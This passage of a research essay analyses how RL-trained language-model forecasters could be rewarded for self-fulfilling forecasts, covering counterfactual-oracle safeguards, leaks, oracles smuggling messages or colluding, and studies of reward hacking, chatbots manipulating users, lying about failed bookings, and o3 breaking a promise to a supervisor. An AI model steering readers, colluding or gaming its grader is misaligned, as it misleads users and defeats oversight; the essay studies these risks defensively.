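With a learned baseline and several rollouts, the result lies between the two extremes. If the developer samples four rollouts and publishes one at random, each has a one-in-four chance of affecting the outcome it is scored on. The average push is then the accuracy column plus a quarter of the influence column. This is zero at 82%, so the forecast settles there. With eight rollouts, it settles at about 81%.

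Publishing the average of the four forecasts has the same effect as publishing one at random, because each rollout contributes a quarter of the published number. The model still settles at 80% with GRPO's baseline and at 82% with a learned baseline.

ReMax, another algorithm, has two versions that would behave differently here. The original 2023 version uses the reward of the model's single most likely answer to the same question as its baseline. That answer is scored on the same outcome, so the uncertainty term cancels and the model settles at 80%. But if the developer always publishes the sampled rollout, a slope above one half is enough to reward moving away from the fixed point, because no other rollout is ever published. The version in Turtel and colleagues' 2025 study has a learned baseline, which would leave the forecast's effect on the outcome in the training signal. On their resolved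 test questions, that version scored 0.190 with seven forecasts combined, and GRPO without the division scored 0.192. Two algorithms that perform almost equally on past events could therefore settle on different forecasts if a developer trained them on live questions and published their forecasts.

The overconfidence described earlier comes from standard GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, not from the forecast's influence on the outcome. Ye and colleagues show that in large groups the model learns as if each outcome's probability had been divided by the spread of rewards under that outcome. For forecasts clustered around 80%, rewards are four times as spread out when the event doesn't happen as when it does. Cases where it doesn't happen therefore count for a quarter as much, and a true probability of 80% affects training as one of about 94% would without the division.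 The distortion grows as the forecasts rise. In Bereket and Leskovec's simulation, the model eventually gave the highest available forecast for every category with a true probability above one half.

In the crowdfunding example, the model would end up announcing 100%, and the campaign would then succeed 84% of the time. Training would have raised the chance of success by four points without rewarding influence, because the forecasts are too high for another reason and readers react to them.

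| Baseline | Rollouts per question | What the developer publishes | Resting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned value | 1 | That rollout | 0.90 |
| Learned value | 4 | One at random, or the average | 0.82 |
| Group average | 4 | One at random, or the average | 0.80 |
| Group average, divided by the standard deviation | 4 | One at random, or the average | 1.00 |
| Reward of the most likely answer | 1, plus the most likely answer | Either of the two | 0.80 |

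All of these figures assume small updates and no other rewards or penalties. Real training also limits how far the model can move in one update, usually by clipping. Bereket and Leskovec found that clipping did not bias the forecasts, but they tested this only on outcomes that the forecasts could not affect.

The influence column is zero under every algorithm when the questions are already resolved, or when training is live but nobody reads the forecasts. Changing the baseline cannot introduce an effect that isn't in the rewards. This covers the training by Ye and colleagues, in which a model searched for evidence and forecast 1,028 resolved Polymarket events from several dates before each one closed. Turtel and colleagues note in *Future-as-Label* that maximising their reward is, on average, the same as fitting the model to the recorded outcomes. This is correct for past events, where the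 choice between supervised learning and policy gradients affects how the model learns to reason but not which forecast is best.

### Small effects and few repeats

Even with a baseline that doesn't remove the forecast's influence, a model needs many outcomes to learn from that influence. In the crowdfunding example, announcing 90% instead of 80% lowers the expected loss by only 0.006, and chance changes the loss on a single campaign by far more. Detecting this improvement at two standard errors would take about 17,000 campaigns with each announcement, or 34,000 in total. At FutureWorld's rate of about 320 usable questions a day, collecting that many would take about three and a half months, even if every question were about a campaign like this one.

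Learning to be accurate is much faster. If the true chance is 80% and nobody reads the forecasts, about 256 shared outcomes are enough to show that 80% scores better than 90%. This is because both forecasts are scored on the same outcomes, so subtracting one score from the other removes most of the noise due to luck. The subtraction also removes the reward for influencing the outcome, so developers who choose GRPO to reduce noise get that protection even if they didn't intend to.

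Gradient training can respond to effects too small to be statistically significant, and small updates can add up over a long run. But when the forecast has little influence on the event, there is also little to learn. If raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the event's probability by only a hundredth of a point, detecting the gain from exaggerating would take more than five billion campaigns with the honest forecast and as many with the best-scoring one.

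Real events also happen only once. A model cannot announce 80% and then 90% for the same election and compare the outcomes, so it has to learn from questions that seem similar, and people may react to forecasts differently from one question to another. Exaggerating the favorite's chances improves the model's score if it attracts donors who like to back a winner, but worsens it if it keeps the favorite's supporters at home. The training updates from these two kinds of question would partly cancel unless the model learned to tell them apart.

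Developers can also unintentionally select for influence after training. Treutlein and Hudson warn that a search over training settings could get around a stop-gradient if it picked the settings with the best total score. Hudson adds competition between companies as another form of selection. Suppose a company runs two versions of its forecaster, one that announces 80% for these campaigns and one that announces 90%, and publishes each version's forecasts for different campaigns. After enough campaigns, the second version will have the better (lower) Brier score, and the company will keep it. Scoring both versions on the same campaigns would reverse the result. The honest version, which announces 80%, would score 0.148 against the other's 0.154 if the company published the 90% forecasts, and 0.160 against 0.170 if it published the 80% ones.

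## Does the counterfactual oracle's safeguard apply to this training?

Subtracting the group's average removes the incentive to exaggerate only under certain conditions, and it gives little protection once an agent can act. Armstrong and O'Rorke's counterfactual oracle does not depend on the learning algorithm in this way, because it is rewarded only for forecasts that nobody read.

In their design, a person asks a question and the oracle writes an answer. A random event then determines whether anyone sees it. Usually the person reads and uses the answer, and the oracle gets no reward, however accurate the answer is. Occasionally the system hides the answer from everyone, which Armstrong calls erasure. An automatic process keeps a copy, waits for the outcome and then rewards the oracle for accuracy.

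For a forecast *p* and a recorded outcome *y*, let *I* be 1 if the system hides the forecast and 0 if someone reads it. The reward is

*I* × *S*(*p*, *y*)

Suppose the system hides a fraction ε of all forecasts, and the event has probability *q*₀ when nobody reads one. The expected reward for announcing *p* is then

ε × *S*(*p*, *q*₀)

The function *f*, which described how readers react, no longer appears. The forecast cannot change ε, because the draw is random, or *q*₀, because *q*₀ describes a world in which nobody reads the forecast. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the oracle does best by announcing *q*₀.

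In the crowdfunding example, a campaign with a published forecast of *p* succeeds with probability 0.64 + 0.2*p*. Suppose a campaign without a forecast attracts less attention and succeeds 70% of the time. The table gives the expected Brier loss of several announced forecasts, depending on which forecasts earn a reward.

| Announced | Loss if the reward comes from forecasts people read | Loss if the reward comes from hidden forecasts |
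|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.178 | 0.210 |
| 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.220 |
| 0.90 | 0.154 | 0.250 |
| 1.00 | 0.160 | 0.300 |

Exaggerating from 80% to 90% improves the score when donors see the number and worsens it when they don't.

The argument assumes that the oracle values only the reward for the current question. Armstrong and O'Rorke therefore treat each question as a separate episode, which ends before anyone reads the answer. An oracle that also valued reward from later questions could use a published answer to make their outcomes easier to predict, even though it earns nothing for the published answer.

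The usual reward is the negative Brier score, which is at most zero, so a published forecast given exactly zero gets a higher reward than almost any hidden one. This favours no particular forecast as long as the draw is random, but it can add noise to the training. A developer can avoid the noise by skipping the update for published forecasts. Under GRPO, a reward of zero has the same effect as skipping the update, because equal rewards for all four rollouts give them all an advantage of zero.

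### From an oracle to a training run

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked whether the design needed a reward-maximising agent at all or would also work with a program that simply predicts the next observation in a sequence. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, answered that a plain predictor is enough. It needs a special message on the occasions when its prediction will stay hidden, and its job is always to predict what would follow that message. The outcome must also be independent of the hidden prediction. For any two forecasts *p* and *p*′, given the same history,

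Pr(outcome | hidden, *p*) = Pr(outcome | hidden, *p*′)

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, described the design in machine learning terms. The model's output must not causally influence the training labels. The model keeps learning while people use it, but only from randomly selected episodes. Other people may see the question as long as the answer stays isolated until the program computes the score.

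Dai originally listed supervised training as another essential feature because he considered it safer than reinforcement learning, but he later added a note saying that he had changed his mind about part of this. For forecasts, the choice between the two matters little once the labels are independent of the forecasts. The reward is already the kind of simple distance between an output and a label that Dai had in mind, and a policy gradient cannot reinforce a forecast's influence on the outcome if the forecast had none.

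The random draw has a separate purpose, which Christiano explains in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* for systems that learn from human labels. If people decide whether to label a case only after the system has dealt with it, and the system cannot predict their decision, the labelled cases cannot differ noticeably from the rest. A system that behaves well on the labelled cases should therefore behave well on the others. Christiano expects this precaution to be overkill in most practical work and would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographic random number generator to pick their training data.

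With forecasts, the guarantee covers only the model's inputs. The questions and evidence look the same whether or not the system will hide the forecast, but the outcomes can differ because readers can react only to a forecast they see.

For a developer, the independence condition means that if a forecast will later contribute to training, nobody who could affect the event may read it before the question resolves.

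### Which training runs follow the rule?

Training on resolved questions satisfies the counterfactual oracle's safeguard without hiding the forecasts, because the events have already happened. Publishing every training forecast from *Future-as-Label* would not have changed the events of 2024. The judge never saw the forecasts, so, as Turtel and colleagues point out, its mistakes add noise without giving the model a reward that it could influence. Forecasts also could not change the events that Afifi and colleagues used, even though their model searched for its own evidence.

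However, these runs lack the rest of Dai's method. The model stops learning before anyone uses it, and its training questions are not a random sample of the ones customers will ask. Training on outcomes that don't depend on the model's predictions removes the incentive to make those predictions come true during training, but it does not guarantee how the model will treat a question when people will read its answer. Hudson lists this as one way performative prediction can arise in a model trained only on historical data.

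FutureWorld comes close to a counterfactual oracle that hides every answer. It stores its forecasts until the outcomes arrive and has no customers, so it doesn't need a random draw to decide which answers to hide. The questions could even be public, and Han and colleagues filter out any that would be unsafe to release. Whether the run hides its answers completely depends on who could open the stored forecasts and what traces its searches leave.

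A live run can also avoid the problem by leaving the outcome out of the reward. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* scores reasoning against written criteria, so making an event happen would not improve the score. But this gives up the main attraction of training on forecasting questions, which is that forecasts can be graded against what happened.

Live training on published forecasts breaks the rule because the developer rewards exactly the answers that would earn no reward under Armstrong and O'Rorke's design. Delaying the reward does not help, because readers have already had the chance to act on the forecast by then.

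For an agent that acts, hiding the forecast is not enough. If the agent has already donated to the campaign, the money stays there whether or not anyone sees the number. Its actions are part of its output, and a hidden episode would have to cancel those as well. Armstrong suggests a more general method for such agents. Let *a* be the agent's action and *â* a harmless default, such as doing nothing, and let *b* stand for the route of influence that the developer wants to rule out. The agent then maximises

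Σ Pr(*b* | *â*) × E[*S* | *b*, *a*]

where the sum runs over all values of *b*. This scores each action as though *b* had turned out the way it would have if the agent had done nothing. Suppose *b* is the total amount donated. An agent that pays the missing sum would then receive a score calculated as if its money had never arrived, so it would gain nothing by paying.

But someone has to estimate those probabilities. GRPO uses only recorded outcomes, which show what happened after the agent's real donation, not what would have happened without it. So for current training methods, the practical option is to prevent the agent from donating.

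### Running it with customers

A company that sells forecasts could still train on live questions if it kept its training forecasts separate from the ones it serves to customers. The model would answer first, and a random draw would then send the forecast either to the customer or into sealed storage for training. The draw must come after the answer because if the prompt revealed which questions were for training, the model could learn to treat them differently, and Christiano's guarantee would no longer hold.

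The company would have to make the draw once per question, not once per rollout. GRPO scores four rollouts on the same outcome, so if a customer sees even one of them, its effect on that outcome could change the reward of all four. Closely related questions should share a draw for the same reason. A published forecast that a central bank will cut rates in June could affect the outcome of a hidden question about a cut before August.

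Customers who receive nothing will ask again. If the company hid 5% of answers, chosen at random separately for each request, 95% of those customers would get a forecast on their second attempt, and it would probably be close to the hidden one. Once the company hides an answer, it therefore has to refuse everyone who asks the same question until the event is over.

The company must also keep published forecasts out of later decisions about the model. When it chooses between two versions, for example, it has to compare them on hidden questions alone.

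Tools need similar treatment. A program can hold back a trade or an email until after the draw and cancel it if the question goes into storage. It can't hold back searches, because the model needs the results before it can answer. Using a stored copy of the web would prevent the searches from leaving traces, but the information would be slightly older.

The supply of training questions would be small. If a company answers 1,000 customer questions a day and hides its forecasts for 5% of them, it gets 50 training questions a day and leaves 50 customers without an answer. At that rate, it would need more than three months to collect 5,120 questions, the number in *Future-as-Label*. The company could instead train on extra questions that no customer asked, as FutureWorld does. No customer would then go without an answer, but the questions would no longer be a random sample of what customers want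 to know. A sensible compromise might be to train mostly on resolved questions and use a small number of hidden customer questions to keep the model up to date.

The random draw also serves as a controlled experiment on the effect of publishing forecasts, because chance alone decides which forecasts people see. In the crowdfunding example, 70% of campaigns with hidden forecasts would succeed, compared with 78% of those with published, safeguarded forecasts. Detecting that difference at two standard errors would take about 240 campaigns of each kind, while detecting a difference of one percentage point would take about 16,600 of each. An overall average can also miss real effects if publication makes some events more likely and others less likely, so it would help to compare similar questions.

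Armstrong proposes looking for such effects by comparing two predictions, one made on the assumption that nobody will read it and one made without that assumption. The gap between them indicates how much the prediction could manipulate events. However, this works only if the model can predict how readers react, which it can't learn from hidden forecasts alone.

### A forecast for a world without readers

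The 78% success rate also reveals what the safeguard costs. The model learns to say 70%, which is right for campaigns without a forecast. After donors have read "70%", the chance is

0.64 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.78

The forecast is therefore 8 points too low for the people who use it, and the exaggerating forecaster's 90% is 8 points too high.

The size of this error depends on how far publishing the unread probability moves the event. The table shows the safeguard applied to the earlier examples.

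| Example | Chance if nobody reads a forecast, which the model announces | Chance after people read it | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdfunding, where a campaign without a forecast does just as well | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Crowdfunding, where it does worse | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Chan's election, where confident forecasts keep supporters at home | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| The simplified Covid-19 outbreak | 1.00 | 0.00 | None |

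In the first row, the safeguard has no downside. The outbreak is the opposite extreme. The model announces that an outbreak is certain, the policymakers impose distancing, and no outbreak follows. The prediction is almost as wrong as it could be, but it is excellent advice because it tells the policymakers what will happen if they do nothing. A forecaster with a Brier reward for published forecasts would have said 50% and let the outbreak happen.

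*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects to that trade. It argues that a person who asks a question already knows they will read the answer, so the premise that nobody reads it is false and the answer describes the wrong world. The paper favors self-consistent forecasts, which are the fixed points of the earlier examples, but acknowledges their weakness, which is that there are usually several and picking one "is an act".

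Armstrong defends the counterfactual answer as easier to interpret. It means "had we not seen this prediction, this is what would have happened", whereas someone who doesn't understand the world very well has no idea where a self-confirming prediction might lie. Both points seem right, and the better answer depends on the use. A government deciding whether to act needs to know what will happen if it doesn't, while a trader needs the probability that will hold once the prediction is published.

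A company could try to serve the trader by adding the measured effect to the forecast. If it published 78% instead of 70%, the campaign's chance of success would rise to 79.6%, and further corrections would bring both the forecast and the chance to the fixed point of 80%. People would make these corrections openly, and the model would still earn no reward for its effect on donors. If there were several fixed points, as in the bank-run example, the company would have to choose which one to publish, but it could at least consider the depositors' interests.

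### Could the model just imagine that nobody reads it?

Because hiding real answers is burdensome, some proposals ask a hypothetical question instead. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI", suggests asking for the probability of an event assuming the system's output has no effect, for instance because someone deletes it immediately. The paper compares this to putting the AI in a virtual sandbox.

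The main weakness, according to the paper, is that the conditional probability has no definite value if the hypothetical scenario contradicts the training data, so any number might seem valid. A model whose forecasts have always been read has never observed a world where they go unread. To address this risk, the paper adds a second copy of the system, which judges whether revealing the first copy's answer could cause harm but cannot change that answer.

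Actually hiding some forecasts addresses the problem more directly, because it produces examples of what happens when nobody reads the forecast. But if forecasts are rarely hidden, those examples may be atypical. Suppose a central bank receives a forecast every morning and one day gets none. Its staff might commission their own report or treat the missing forecast as a warning. The hidden forecast is then scored on a day when the bank behaved unusually, and the model is trained to predict such days. Hiding a larger share of the forecasts would make their absence routine, but more people would have to do without them.

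### Other forecasters are still talking

A company can hide its own forecasts but not its competitors'. In the discussion under Dai's post, a commenter imagines several groups that each build a counterfactual oracle to predict the stock market. When one group hides an answer, people can still read the others' answers. The oracles could then learn from one another's effects on the market and end up making manipulative predictions, even though each trains only on its own unread answers.

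In the crowdfunding example, suppose two companies start with forecasts of 70%, and donors read one company's forecast whenever the other hides its own. Each company then trains on campaigns that succeed 78% of the time and moves its forecast to 78%. The next round moves both forecasts to 79.6%, and they approach the fixed point of 80%. The companies have no reason to go on to 90%, because neither company's training forecasts affect the outcomes used to score them.

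This is better than exaggeration, but it can still do harm when there are several fixed points. If both companies started by giving a bank a 65% chance of a run, their forecasts and the actual risk would gradually rise to 90%.

The commenter proposes that all the groups hide their answers on the same occasions, using the same random numbers. If two companies each independently hide 5% of their forecasts, both will hide their forecasts on a given question only one time in 400, and with three companies, all three will do so one time in 8,000. Competitors would therefore have to agree on a shared draw and know about every other forecaster whose opinion affects the event. This hardly matters for most questions. For example, a hidden forecast of tomorrow's temperature in Dallas is equally safe whatever anyone else publishes.

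### Messages from a world nobody wanted

Some objections concern much more powerful systems. In one, an oracle predicts the text of next year's newspapers as they would be if nobody read its prediction. In that unread world, a hostile AI takes control during the year, including control of the newspapers. It could fill them with text that would persuade people in the real world, who do read the prediction, to build the same AI sooner. The oracle could pass on this text without any hostile intention of its own, because it would be rewarded for reproducing the text correctly.

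Dai lists a closely related danger. The oracle might expect a hostile AI or an unfriendly government to gain control of its training data or reward, and so give an answer that benefits them at the user's expense. If the periods covered by several oracles overlap, a message could also be passed back in time in steps, from one oracle's prediction to an earlier one's.

A good deal has to go wrong for this to happen. The hostile AI has to arise in the world where the oracle's answer goes unread, without the oracle's help and before the question resolves. It also has to be willing to work for the benefit of a copy in another world that gives it nothing in return. Short forecasting periods make it less likely that the AI arises in time, and gaps between the periods break any chain from one to the next.

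Two oracles might also cooperate without communicating. Each could include instructions in its published answers for building an AI that rewards the other whenever the other's answer is hidden. Neither is rewarded for its own published answers, so it loses nothing by including the instructions. Hiding both answers at the same time would prevent this, as would keeping answers too short to contain instructions. There is no evidence that present forecasting models reason like this, and a question about tomorrow's weather gives them very little opportunity to act on it. The objection is stronger for a future system that writes long reports about events years away.

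### Leaks and later episodes

Ordinary leaks are a more immediate concern. Employees watch training runs, often on dashboards that display sample outputs. A search provider can see searches about a particular bank's solvency. If the developer releases an updated model every day, outsiders can ask the new version an unresolved question and get an answer close to the stored one.

A small leak in the crowdfunding example would do limited damage. Under an algorithm that counts the forecast's effect on the outcome, the best announcement rises from 70% to about 71% if one in ten training forecasts reaches the donors before the campaign ends, and to 77.5% if half do. The safeguard weakens gradually as long as the forecaster can only announce numbers. But an agent that finds a way to donate in secret can make the campaign succeed every time, however well the developer protects the forecasts from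 leaking.

Alex Turner, commenting on Dai's post, doubted that anyone could assume the isolation, because the loss is calculated by a physical computer that is not truly independent of the oracle. Turner argued that relying on a grading system that is hard to hack brings back the old problem of confining a system that is looking for ways out. Dai replied that storing the output in a memory buffer and comparing it with an independent label seemed much less risky than letting people see it first. Dai's answer is persuasive for current forecasting models, since a stored probability does nothing until the scoring program reads it. Turner's concern is about systems that could attack the scoring program, which they could still do if their answers were hidden from people.

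The assumption that the model cares only about the current episode also needs checking. Another participant in the discussion gives a counterexample, an algorithm that scrambles the whole network after every failure and leaves it unchanged after every success. Over a long run, the network that survives will behave in ways that also lead to success in later episodes. Gradient descent has no such tendency, because the gradient for one episode moves the model away from accepting a worse score now for a better one later. According to another reply, most commonly used algorithms converge, at least roughly, on maximizing the reward within each episode.

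Forecasting companies could reintroduce the problem through how they choose which models to keep. If a company keeps a model while its monthly scores are good and replaces it after a bad month, the company selects for anything that improves later scores. A forecast published in March could then help keep the model in use by making April's hidden questions easier, even though no single training update rewarded that effect.

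### Would shorter answers be enough?

Armstrong and O'Rorke's paper also describes a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a short list of permitted answers. People may read every answer, and the protection comes from how little information each answer carries. A probability in whole percentage points carries less than 7 bits, because there are only about a hundred possible values and 7 bits can distinguish 128. The forecasts in *Future-as-Label* range from 0.001 to 0.999, which is just under 10 bits at three decimal places, and Turtel and colleagues let only the number leave the model. An explanation of a thousand tokens would carry about a thousand bits even if each token contributed only one.

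A ten-bit answer is too short to contain a persuasive argument or hostile code, but it can still be a self-fulfilling forecast. Any reasonable list of permitted answers would include the exaggerated 90% in the crowdfunding example and the 100% that frightens a bank's depositors. Keeping answers short therefore limits what a forecaster can tell its readers without removing the reward for influencing them.

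Many short answers can also add up to a long message. At whole percentage points, FutureWorld's 2,000 daily forecasts would together carry about 13,000 bits, enough for a page of text if the rollouts could coordinate and someone read them side by side. Armstrong and O'Rorke discuss a smaller version, in which two oracles each supply five bits of a ten-bit answer. If nobody can check the first half before receiving the second, each oracle could deliver half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rorke recommend questions that people can break into parts and verify one at a time. This is hard to do with forecasts because nobody can check them against the outcome until the event is over.

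## Could a model trained only on past events still try to make its forecasts come true?

Training on resolved questions never rewards a forecaster for influencing an event, but the company that trained it may later publish its forecasts of unresolved events. Whether those forecasts stay honest depends on what the model learned, which its rewards only partly determine. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Hudson and Treutlein point out that several policies would score equally well on historical data and behave differently only when a forecast can affect its own outcome.

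### Three models with the same training score

In the crowdfunding example, 70% of campaigns succeed if nobody reads a forecast, and publishing a forecast of *p* changes the chance of success to 0.64 + 0.2*p*. Suppose three models have trained on thousands of past campaigns that had no published forecasts. Each has learned to answer 70%, which earns the best score. The company then starts publishing their forecasts.

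A *truthful* model outputs its estimate of what will happen, without using the score to choose its answer. It may ignore the forecast's effect on readers and give 70%, or account for that effect and give 80%, which is still correct after donors have seen it. Either way, it does not favor campaigns that are easier to predict.

A *score-maximising* model picks the number with the best expected score and counts the number's effect on donors. It says 90%.

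A *reward-seeking* model tries to get the reward itself, so its answer depends on whether and how it expects to be graded. If it expects a program to compare the published forecast with the outcome, it also forecasts 90%. If it expects a person to rate the answer on the spot, it writes whatever will impress that person. Arun imagines a model called Requiem whose one-month forecasts are excellent. Its forecast of an election three months away is beautifully argued but unreliable, because in training a reward model always graded its long-range forecasts immediately, on how they looked.

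| Model | Forecast for a past campaign | Published forecast for an open one | Success rate after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful, overlooks readers | 70% | 70% | 78% |
| Truthful, allows for readers | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Score-maximising | 70% | 90% | 82% |
| Reward-seeking, expects a grade based on the outcome | 70% | 90% | 82% |
| Reward-seeking, expects a reader's rating | 70% | Whatever the reader likes | Depends on the number |

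The second column is the same in every row, so no benchmark of past events can distinguish these models, however many questions it contains.

The models also differ when an event has several fixed points. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes an event that has an 80% chance of happening if the oracle announces 80% and a 30% chance if it announces 30%. A score-maximising model would announce 80%, because the expected Brier loss is 0.16 rather than 0.21. A truthful model has no reason to favour either answer, so its choice depends on something incidental, such as which one it finds first.

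Training on past events also leaves open whether a model cares about its score only until it answers or still wants the forecast to prove right afterwards. Wanting this makes no difference in training, where the model can't act after it answers, but it matters a great deal if the model later can, for example by sending email. A model might also care about its total score over all the questions it will ever answer. If it wanted to maximise its total accuracy, it would benefit from a rapid stream of easy questions, and if it wanted to minimise its total error, it would benefit from being asked nothing.

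### Which of them does training favour?

Hudson and Treutlein give one reason to expect training to produce a truthful model rather than a score-maximising one. Both models have to estimate the probability of the event. The truthful model then reports its estimate, while the score-maximising model has to work out which report would score best. For past events, the best report under a proper scoring rule is always the original estimate, so training does not reward the extra step.

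The argument is reasonable but weaker for language models than for a network that learns forecasting from scratch. A language model has already learned what a Brier score is, and it reasons in text before it answers, so it can compare the expected scores of 90% and 80% in a sentence or two. Hudson lists comparing possible predictions by their expected score as one way that a forecaster could come to exploit its influence without any training on influence.

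*Underspecification of Oracle AI* is less hopeful about stronger guarantees. It argues that the safest oracle would be blind to every effect of its predictions, but that such an oracle is unlikely to arise by default, and it offers no training method that would make one more likely. A truthful model need not be blind in this way, since it can account for donors reading its forecast without aiming to steer them. A reply in the discussion under the essay says a model would more likely than not care only about the current question, but adds that "there is no gradient pushing towards it" and that there is no way yet to test for it.

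### Could a model work out the strategy for itself?

The argument for worry is that a capable model could learn from text about bank runs, stock tips and self-fulfilling prophecies that publishing a forecast sometimes makes it come true, and that such a forecast scores well. The model could then try this strategy on a question where it would work, even if its training included no examples of it. The counterargument is that knowing about a strategy is different from having a reason to use it, and training on past events never reinforced a forecast for influencing anyone.

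The first argument is clearly right about knowledge but less convincing about skill, because a model that misjudges its readers, as in Chan's election example, can score worse than an honest one. A future model that understands people better would misjudge them less often.

The model could still have a motive to make its forecasts come true, even though the reply is right about the forecasting training. The forecasting runs start from general models that have already been through other training, and a model that learned to pursue rewards while writing code could continue to do so when it makes forecasts.

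Training documents can also change a model's behaviour, even if nobody rewards that behaviour. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed reward hacking (earning a reward by cheating instead of doing the task) without demonstrating it. This could raise or lower the rate of cheating, depending on what the documents claimed about the AI model Claude. The team presents the work as preliminary, but it suggests that a model trained on many articles claiming that AI forecasters manipulate their readers might become somewhat more likely to do so, and that articles claiming the opposite might make it less likely.

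In the closest experiment on forecasting itself, Hudson trained small neural networks in an artificial world with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. A simulated decision-maker read a network's predictions for each action and then chose one. When training let the network benefit from its effect on the choice, it learned to steer the decision-maker towards actions with predictable results. Its predictions for the chosen action were accurate, but its predictions across all actions became much worse. Training a network on historical data first made no major difference, and it still learned to steer. In another experiment, the steering decreased when Hudson removed the benefit for a network that had already learned to steer. Hudson compares removing the benefit to training on historical data alone.

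Such training therefore discourages influence when exaggeration makes predictions worse. But these networks could not read, reason about their situation or infer that a rewarding opportunity existed before encountering one, so the experiments do not test the argument from general knowledge.

### Can the model tell past questions from live ones?

Training on past events penalises a score-maximising model that cannot tell those events from live ones. If it treats a past campaign as though donors would read the forecast, it forecasts 90% instead of 70% and its score is 0.04 worse on average. Training would soon discourage the exaggeration.

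Suppose instead that the model recognises 99% of past campaigns as past. It then exaggerates on only 1% of them, and its average loss rises by 0.0004 per question. Detecting that increase at two standard errors would take about 8,800 questions, more than the 5,120 in *Future-as-Label*. A model that recognised every past campaign would incur no extra loss for training to correct.

A model exaggerates less when it is unsure whether donors will see its forecast. If it puts the chance at 50%, it reports 77.5%, the same as when half of the training forecasts leaked. Reporting this on a past campaign worsens its score by about 0.006 on average, so training still discourages it. The model can improve its score either by reporting honestly on every question or by getting better at recognising past ones, though honest reporting seems easier to learn.

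A model can probably recognise past questions fairly easily. They carry old dates, and the evidence provided stops at a cutoff. If the model can search, filters reject many pages, or the tools imitate an old version of the web. A customer's question has today's date and may say what the customer plans to do with the answer. Developers could remove some of these clues by using the same format in training and deployment, but they could not easily remove the customer's reasons for asking.

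A truthful model benefits from telling past events from future ones only because it then knows which readers' reactions to account for. The ability is dangerous only if the model also aims for a high score or reward, and evidence about whether models do comes from outside forecasting.

### Older experiments in which influence paid

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learning programs that could make their own future tasks easier in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They distinguish an incentive that is present, meaning that some behaviour would improve performance, from one that is revealed, meaning that the learning algorithm would find that behaviour. In one test, a program plays a repeated game against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. Training rewards only the current round's score,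 so the program should never learn to cooperate.

Ordinary training passed this test almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that happened to cooperate scored better and survived, so many populations ended up cooperating. Q-learning failed in three of five runs even without this selection, and in those runs cooperation stayed at around 80% to 90%. Because it rarely changed its move, most rounds in which it cooperated came after another round of cooperation, and it attributed the benefit of the earlier move to the current one.

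The team could largely fix this by moving each learner to a different copy of the game at every step, so that another learner received the benefit of its last move. The fix did not work in a more complex simulation of news recommendation, where population-based training predicted users' clicks more accurately but also changed their interests faster and further. This extra shift appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above about 60%.

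These learners were extremely simple, and the one in the repeated game had only a single adjustable number, so the experiments give no evidence about a model that infers an opportunity to influence outcomes. But they show that a training method which ignores influence can lose that property when someone adds a round of selection, as a company does when it keeps whichever forecaster has the best record with customers.

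Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this question in language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user was considering trying something harmful, such as smoking. Users who tried it had a pleasant experience in the simulation and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks because this made users much more likely to go ahead, which led to better ratings.

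The team set up a therapy setting in which only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. It scored the same as before training on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Filtering the training data with a second model helped in some settings but backfired in another, where a booking assistant that had learned to lie about failed bookings began talking users out of the trip instead.

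The simulated users were far more predictable than real ones, and Williams and colleagues ran no experiment with people. Their chatbot was also rewarded for manipulation from the start, unlike a forecaster trained on past events. The finding about the 2% is the most relevant to forecasting. A language model can learn to behave badly only in situations where doing so is rewarded, so a forecaster could in principle be honest about the weather and past elections but exaggerate about crowdfunding. The harmful habits also often carried over from one setting to another, which later research has examined in more detail.

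### Does reward-seeking carry over to new tasks?

*Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, a 2024 essay, lists three ways a model might come to cheat on a task: it might copy human examples, discover the cheat by chance during training, or carry the habit over from other tasks. Only the third could lead a forecaster to exploit its readers without ever having been rewarded for doing so.

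Several experiments have since found that habits of this kind spread to new tasks. *School of Reward Hacks* describes fine-tuning four models on more than a thousand examples of harmless cheating, in tasks such as writing poems and simple functions. The models then chose less knowledgeable graders when they could, and when asked to write their own reward functions, they gave themselves the maximum reward. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to cheat in a small testbed also cheated on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and, less often, on harder problems from LeetCode.

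Such models may not be seeking reward. In the discussion of *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, a post about the same dataset, one of the researchers agrees that the examples do not distinguish learning to do whatever the grading criteria mention from learning to do whatever scores well. A model seeking reward would have avoided a behaviour that it had been told would lose points, but on some questions the trained models were worse at avoiding it than the original model.

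Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, designed an experiment to separate the two. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards. For example, one copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty, while the other copy's documents described the reverse. Both copies then did the same tasks. If each copy did more of what it had been taught the grader rewards than the other copy did, beliefs about the grader had caused the difference.

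They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
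|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
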